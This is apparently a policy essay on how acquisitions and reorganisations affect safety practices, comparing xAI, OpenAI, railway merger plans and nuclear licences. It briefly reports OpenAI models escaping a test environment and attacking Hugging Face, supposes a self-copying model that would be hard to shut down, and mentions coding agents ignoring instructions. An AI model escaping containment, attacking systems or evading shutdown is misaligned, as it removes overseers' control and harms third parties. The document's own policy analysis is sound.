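
### xAI, SpaceX and Cursor

Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and it bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in February 2026, and xAI took the name SpaceXAI five months later (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). The merger gave xAI a new corporate owner, but Musk stayed in charge and xAI kept competing with the other labs. The merger is therefore only weak evidence of how new ownership or fewer rivals would affect safety practices.

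xAI already had a mixed record of keeping its safety commitments. It published a draft policy on catastrophic risks in February 2025 and planned to release a revised version within three months, but took about six. Anyone who finds a late or missing safety document from after the merger should remember that xAI had missed deadlines before.

In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI promoted to a leadership position in 2024, alleges that the company dismissed him in September 2025 for insisting on safeguards for its chatbot, Grok. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that he was about to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected it. The two companies did not immediately respond to requests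 for comment.

If Kim's account is right, xAI lost an advocate for safety five months before the merger. Anyone comparing xAI before and after the merger would miss his departure if they started in February 2026, and might wrongly blame SpaceX for it if they started earlier. Ba also left xAI in February 2026, within days of the merger. By Kim's account, Ba had been an obstacle to safety testing, but it is unclear whether his successors were more supportive of it.

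SpaceX's safety record gives some cause for concern. In 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries to SpaceX workers, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture. SpaceX has defended its record and said it trains staff extensively. Hospitals acquired by poorly rated buyers tended to become poorly rated too, so it is reasonable to ask how SpaceX would affect safety at xAI. But preventing factory injuries and testing whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon require different experts and methods. A shared attitude to warnings from staff could still affect both, and Kim's lawsuit may eventually produce evidence about that.

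Neither company has published how many safety staff xAI had before and after the merger. Tests of how xAI's models behave would be an indirect substitute, but a poor result from a Grok model released after the merger would not by itself show that the merger had made Grok worse.

A tester could better estimate the merger's effect by giving the same tasks to Grok models from before and after it, and to rival models released at about the same times. A difference-in-differences comparison would then show whether Grok had improved or worsened relative to its rivals. Any change could still reflect training methods that xAI chose before February 2026.

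DevOps.com reported that SpaceX also bought Cursor, a tool for writing and editing code with AI agents, and had renamed it Grok Build by early December 2026. Before the purchase, Cursor's customers could choose among models from several labs. The deal therefore combined an AI model supplier with a company that distributed its rivals' models as well as its own.

Safety practice at a coding tool mostly concerns what an agent may do without asking, such as deleting files, installing software or sending a customer's code to an outside server. The default permissions before and after a sale, the terms on storing customers' code, and the time the company takes to fix security flaws reported by outsiders are better evidence of change than a new name. Programmers also have some protection if they can switch models when an agent built on one lab's model keeps ignoring instructions, but the new owner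 has a commercial reason to remove that option.

### OpenAI's reorganisation without a buyer

OpenAI reorganised its safety teams twice in the summer of 2026, although it had not been acquired or merged with a rival. In July its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years.

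A safety team inside a research division may have more influence on how engineers build a model, because it takes part from the start. But it may find it harder to delay a release, because its manager is responsible for research progress as well as safety. After the death in Tempe, by contrast, Uber's self-driving unit took responsibility for operational safety away from the people running the tests.

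The second change caused a public dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to prevent it. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain, who was by then its head of safety.

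*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the Financial Times disputes that senior staff in existing teams now have responsibility for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two disagree about whether people divided this way are still a team. Constantin's article first presented the closure as fact. A day later it added OpenAI's denial and admitted that the publication should have asked for comment beforehand. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

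Whether someone still combines the separate findings matters more for safety than the name does. For example, the cybersecurity group might find that a model is good at breaking into computers, but not alarmingly so, while the group studying self-improvement finds that it can copy and modify its own software. Each result might be acceptable alone, but a model with both abilities could be hard to shut down. A single team would probably notice this, but separate groups need a manager, presumably Jain, with the time and authority to put the results together before a release.

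Weeks before OpenAI's reported reorganisation, its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reportedly described the reorganisation as streamlining before a public share sale. A company preparing for new shareholders may face some of the same pressure to cut costs and simplify as one that has just been bought.

OpenAI abandoned a safety commitment without a change of ownership. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, set up to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders had resigned. Any study of AI mergers would need to compare acquired companies with independent ones like OpenAI. If safety teams break up about as often at independent labs as at acquired ones, a researcher who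 looked only at acquired companies would wrongly blame the new owners.

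## Legal duties and shared standards that outlast a company

OpenAI was free to dissolve its superalignment team because nobody outside the company could enforce its promise. By contrast, before large American railways merge, they must show a federal safety agency how they will keep trains safe while they combine staff, rules and equipment. The government introduced this requirement after a series of fatal accidents at a newly merged railway.

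### The accidents that led to the rule

Union Pacific took over Southern Pacific, another railway in the western United States, in 1996. Between 22 June and 31 August 1997, the merged company had five major collisions, which killed five employees and two trespassers. Accidents in its rail yards killed four more employees. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, sent in up to 80 inspectors that August and another 87 in November, according to its *Safety Assurance and Compliance Program Report*.

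FRA concluded that differences between the two companies' cultures had played a key role. Senior managers wanted safe operations, but managers in the field concentrated on efficiency, and some employees didn't know which took priority. Many employees said managers had harassed them for delaying trains to follow safety rules, although inspectors found individual cases hard to prove. Dispatchers, who control train movements, had too much work and too little training. The first of the five collisions, in Devine, Texas, began with a dispatcher's mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Dispatching Problems Led to Fatal Union Pacific Freight Train Head-On Collision* (1998) also blamed procedures and training at the dispatching centre.

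The merged railway had cut at least 1,500 jobs, according to the Federal Register's *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, Acquisitions of Control* (1998), the notice that proposed the new rule. The railway paid experienced Southern Pacific staff to leave, then let Union Pacific crews work on territory whose operating rules they had not learned. It could have avoided some of this loss of experience by keeping staff until their replacements knew the routes.

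Other railways had made different mistakes. When Burlington Northern and Santa Fe combined to form BNSF, the new company told staff to identify trains by the letters BNSF and a locomotive number. Two locomotives, one from each old railway, could then have the same name, though each numbering system had been safe on its own. After Wisconsin Central bought a smaller railway that was short of staff, it sent managers to repair track and run trains, so they had less time to supervise, which a count of managers would not have shown.

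### What a safety integration plan must contain

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, and Acquisitions* (2002) requires merging railways' plans to cover 12 subjects, including training, dispatching, hazardous materials and computer systems. For each subject, the railways must describe how they differ, which rules the merged company will follow and how it will adopt them. They must also commit staff and money and set a timetable.

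The first subject on the list is corporate culture, which the rule defines as the commitments, instructions and practices by which managers and employees run their railway. The 1998 draft also included managers' attitudes, which would be harder for an inspector to check. Suppose one railway expects a worker who sees a fault to stop the train, while the other expects the worker to call a supervisor first. The plan would have to describe this difference and explain, step by step, how the merged company will arrive at one safe practice.

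If jobs will change, the railways must also report current and planned staff numbers, including those for managers who oversee safety programmes. Under a similar rule, General Motors would have had to tell a regulator how many of Cruise's safety managers it intended to keep.

The procedure has five main steps:

1. The railways apply to the Surface Transportation Board (STB), which decides whether they may merge. They must send FRA a proposed safety plan within 60 days.
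2. FRA asks for changes until it is satisfied that the plan gives "a reasonable assurance of safety at every step".
3. FRA sends its findings to the STB's environmental staff, who use them in a draft report on the merger.
4. If the STB approves the merger and adopts the plan, it makes compliance a condition of its approval, as the Surface Transportation Board explained when it issued its own half of the rule in 2002.
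5. FRA monitors the work and reports to the STB for up to five years. It can reject changes to the plan and penalise a railway that does not follow it.

A review by the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has changed at least one plan. CSX, a large eastern railway, filed a plan in August 2021 for its purchase of the smaller Pan Am Railways and revised it that December in response to comments from FRA and others, according to FRA (2023).

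The rule applies when railways intend to combine their operations. It does not cover a company that closes, and a buyer that keeps the two operations separate needs a plan only if FRA asks for one. A similar rule for self-driving cars would have covered Uber's sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora and probably Cruise's absorption, but not Argo's closure.

### Did the first plans work?

Norfolk Southern and CSX wrote the first plans before the rule existed, when they divided the railway Conrail between them. The FRA had found no systematic safety plan in their application, so in November 1997 the STB gave them 30 days to write one. They took over Conrail's lines on 1 June 1999.

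The Federal Railroad Administration (2000) reported mixed results for the rest of that year. Reportable train accidents at both railways fell to their lowest level in three years, and total casualties were the lowest on record. But the new computer systems often failed to produce the documents that identify hazardous cargo. Inspectors also found more defects during the first four months, and several trains nearly collided. The agency planned to cover runaway trains on mountain slopes and further problems with hazardous-cargo documents in its next report.

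The Conrail plans covered both computer systems and hazardous materials. The railways had tested the new systems, but often with too little data to show how many errors the systems would make. By December 1999, FRA nevertheless counted most of the plans' items as complete or covered by continuing programmes. A regulator who checked only whether the railways had finished their tasks would have missed one of the most serious hazards.

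Injury figures give the plans only weak support. By 20 August 1999, Norfolk Southern had counted 36 reportable injuries in its region of former Conrail lines, compared with 63 under Conrail in the same period a year earlier, according to letters released by the Surface Transportation Board (2000). Injuries fell by 17% on CSX's former Conrail lines, but by 23% across the whole CSX system. The system-wide figure includes the former Conrail lines, so injuries on CSX's older lines probably fell even more, and something other than the takeover must have been making CSX safer.

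The choice of starting date matters here too. Four Conrail employees died in accidents in January 1999, after the STB had approved the deal but before the new owners took over. When a union asked for closer oversight, FRA replied that the deaths had no direct connection with the acquisition, because Conrail's managers were still running the railway under its existing rules. That may be right, but people can become distracted or start looking for other jobs once they know their employer is about to disappear. A study that started on the day of the handover would miss any such effect.

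Conrail's takeover still went better than Union Pacific's. The first death of a train service worker on the former Conrail lines came five months after the handover, and FRA's preliminary review found no link to the merger. But FRA had assigned 43 people to monitor the three railways, so close supervision may have helped as much as the plans.

### Union Pacific's next merger

Union Pacific now wants to buy Norfolk Southern and create the first coast-to-coast American freight railway. Union Pacific's lines are in the west and Norfolk Southern's are in the east, so the deal would remove few direct local rivals. It would mainly change who owns Norfolk Southern.

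The Surface Transportation Board (STB) rejected Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern's first merger application as incomplete in January 2026. It accepted a revised version in May but paused the case to get more information (STB, *STB Accepts UP-NS Merger Application for Consideration*, 2026). The case resumed on 18 August. In September, Union Pacific (2026) announced that the STB had unanimously refused to dismiss the case, which Progressive Railroading also reported in *STB denies motions seeking summary denial of UP-NS merger*. The STB must complete an environmental review before it decides (STB, *Schedule*, 2026).

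Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern intend to combine their operations over three years, according to their *Safety Integration Plan* (2026), filed in its current form on 30 April. At first they would keep separate operating rules, dispatching centres and signals. They would then mostly adopt Union Pacific's methods, with additions from Norfolk Southern.

Like Uber's unit and Cruise, Norfolk Southern rebuilt its safety practice after a public disaster, the 2023 derailment of one of its trains at East Palestine, Ohio. The company hired consultants from the nuclear industry, who made 18 main recommendations, and it now has 26 field safety staff, up from four a few years ago. It also runs a trial that lets employees report close calls confidentially and without punishment. Union Pacific expects to join that programme if the final terms are acceptable, in which case the buyer will have adopted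 a reporting practice from the company it bought.

Other promises are much vaguer. The companies say they will "assess" how to combine their employee feedback systems and review how to organise the safety department. An inspector can't easily tell whether a railway has broken a promise to assess something. The rule calls for specific measures, so FRA has grounds to ask for more detail before it approves the plan.

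In 2024, before the merger, Union Pacific surveyed more than 27,000 employees about its safety culture with help from an outside company. If the merged railway asked the same questions a year after the takeover, it would have the before-and-after survey that is missing for acquisitions of technology companies. It would also need a pre-merger survey of Norfolk Southern's staff, because employees of the acquired company usually have a harder time. Union Pacific has also made a "jobs-for-life" agreement with one union, SMART-MD. That should help it avoid repeating its mistake of the 1990s, when it paid experienced people to leave.

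### Licences, permits and AI laws

Under section 50.80 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, nobody can transfer a nuclear reactor's licence without the commission's written consent, even indirectly by selling the parent company. The buyer must show the same technical and financial qualifications as an applicant for a new licence. The existing safety conditions still apply after the sale, and they can continue after the reactor closes because its owner remains responsible for it until the commission ends the licence.

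These rules already covered the reactor sales that Hausman studied, which may partly explain why safety did not get worse under the new owners. Those results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when nobody checks the buyer.

Permits for self-driving cars give regulators much less control over a sale. California can suspend the permit of a company that operates in the state, but no safety regulator had to decide whether Aurora was competent to take over Uber's unit. A regulator can use a settlement to impose a duty on future owners, as NHTSA did with Cruise, but only after something has gone wrong.

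Neither American nor EU law appears to require an AI company to show, before a sale, how its safety practices will continue afterward. The EU's AI Act comes closest to creating duties that pass to a buyer. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. A buyer that becomes the provider takes on these duties, but it doesn't have to keep the seller's safety team or tests.

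California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make an important change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. A new owner could therefore weaken a framework, but would have to disclose the change.

| Technology | Safety approval before a change of owner | What the buyer must show |
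|---|---|---|
| Large railways | FRA must approve a plan if operations will combine | How each step of the merger will be safe |
| Nuclear reactors | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must consent | Technical and financial competence |
| Self-driving cars | None for the sale itself | Nothing about the sale, though it may need permits to operate |
| Frontier AI | None | Nothing before the sale; the provider's general duties apply afterwards |

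### Standards that more than one company can use

A company can also pass on its methods without being sold, by helping to write an industry standard. Nat Beuse told a House committee on 2 February 2022 that the US Department of Transportation had listed three standards for self-driving vehicles in 2017, and that there were 20 by 2021. During that period, several developers were running out of money or looking for buyers.

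Some companies that later left the business contributed to this work. Ford and General Motors founded the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium with Toyota in 2019, and Uber's unit joined before its sale. The group's first guide covered how to choose, train and supervise test drivers, an area where Uber's unit had one of its main failures in Tempe. Any developer can still use the guide.

The number of standards is weak evidence of safer driving, because most are voluntary and a company may follow only the easy parts. It is also hard to tell which member contributed a particular rule. As with Uber's published framework, a company that copies a rule without knowing the reasons for it may later drop it to save money.

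### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

In its 2018 charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Felstead quoted the clause as part of the charter in 2025. There is no sign that OpenAI has ever acted on it.

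If OpenAI kept this promise, the race would have one fewer competitor without the loss of staff and knowledge that usually follows a closure. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone knows who is ahead, the leader could also be more careful. But OpenAI's help might speed up the leader's work, as pooling resources does in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

The promise is easy to avoid because OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor is safety-conscious and how close it is to success. Two labs could each sincerely believe they were ahead, or that the other was too careless to deserve help. A new owner or chief executive could also rewrite the charter. Even a company that wanted to honour the clause might need legal advice first, because antitrust law usually forbids competitors from formally agreeing to stop competing.

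### Joint safety work and antitrust law

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have chosen to cooperate on safety while still competing. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that they had been working together for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. He asked the government to mediate or at least permit cooperation, because labs that coordinated on their own might break antitrust law.

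Felstead describes several ways labs could cooperate, such as testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, or telling each other about accidents and near-misses. They could also share computing power for safety research, or agree to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold. The legal risk depends on what they agree to do. Courts might treat a joint pause as a restriction of output, while exchanging technical details could reveal commercially sensitive plans. American regulators' joint guidelines on acceptable cooperation between competitors ceased to apply in 2024. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage useful safety work.

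Smaller companies have reason to worry about such agreements. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, accused the leading labs of wanting to write rules for everyone else and called the plan "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, a combination he thought would protect them from new competitors.

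Lehane replied that OpenAI did not expect to need an exemption, since airlines already share sensitive safety information. Some legal experts agree, pointing to government guidance that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks.

The airline comparison applies to sharing safety information but not to agreeing to slow development. Airlines tell each other about faults and near-misses, but they do not agree to run fewer flights. A lab that warned its competitors about a model escaping from a test environment would be doing much the same. Labs that agreed to train new models more slowly would be limiting output, even if their motive was safety. In Gan's model, agreeing on speed is what reduces the pressure to race, so the most useful agreement is also the hardest to defend under antitrust law.

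A bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give the labs a limited exemption to share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that the bill has become part of a defence bill, and that the exemption would not cover an agreement to slow down. OpenAI also supports a bill that would require only the leading labs to accept independent audits. That weakens the charge that it wants to burden smaller competitors, though the largest companies could still influence what the auditors look for.

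The three labs are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Self-driving companies set up their consortium in a similar way, but they had less power over smaller competitors than the leading labs have now. Gomez's objection would be much weaker if smaller companies could vote on the standards and see the evidence behind them.

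### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after Lehane's announcement, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast the labs develop new models.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. In Gan's model, if all three labs had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If they coordinated their speed instead, it would fall to well below 10%. These figures are rough and depend on the same assumed inputs as Gan's other results, but the gap is large enough to suggest that safety spending alone is a poor substitute for a speed limit.

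One careful lab could not make up for the lack of a limit. When a single lab in the model slows to the pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow down too, but not to that pace. Gan finds that labs would also stop racing if each published its capability research immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, labs keep some research private and publish the rest late, and publishing would also help foreign competitors.

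The accord is also weaker than a railway's safety plan if a signatory is acquired. A railway that abandons its plan can face fines and other enforcement. The accord has no penalties, so a company that bought one of the labs could abandon the commitments as easily as the lab itself could.
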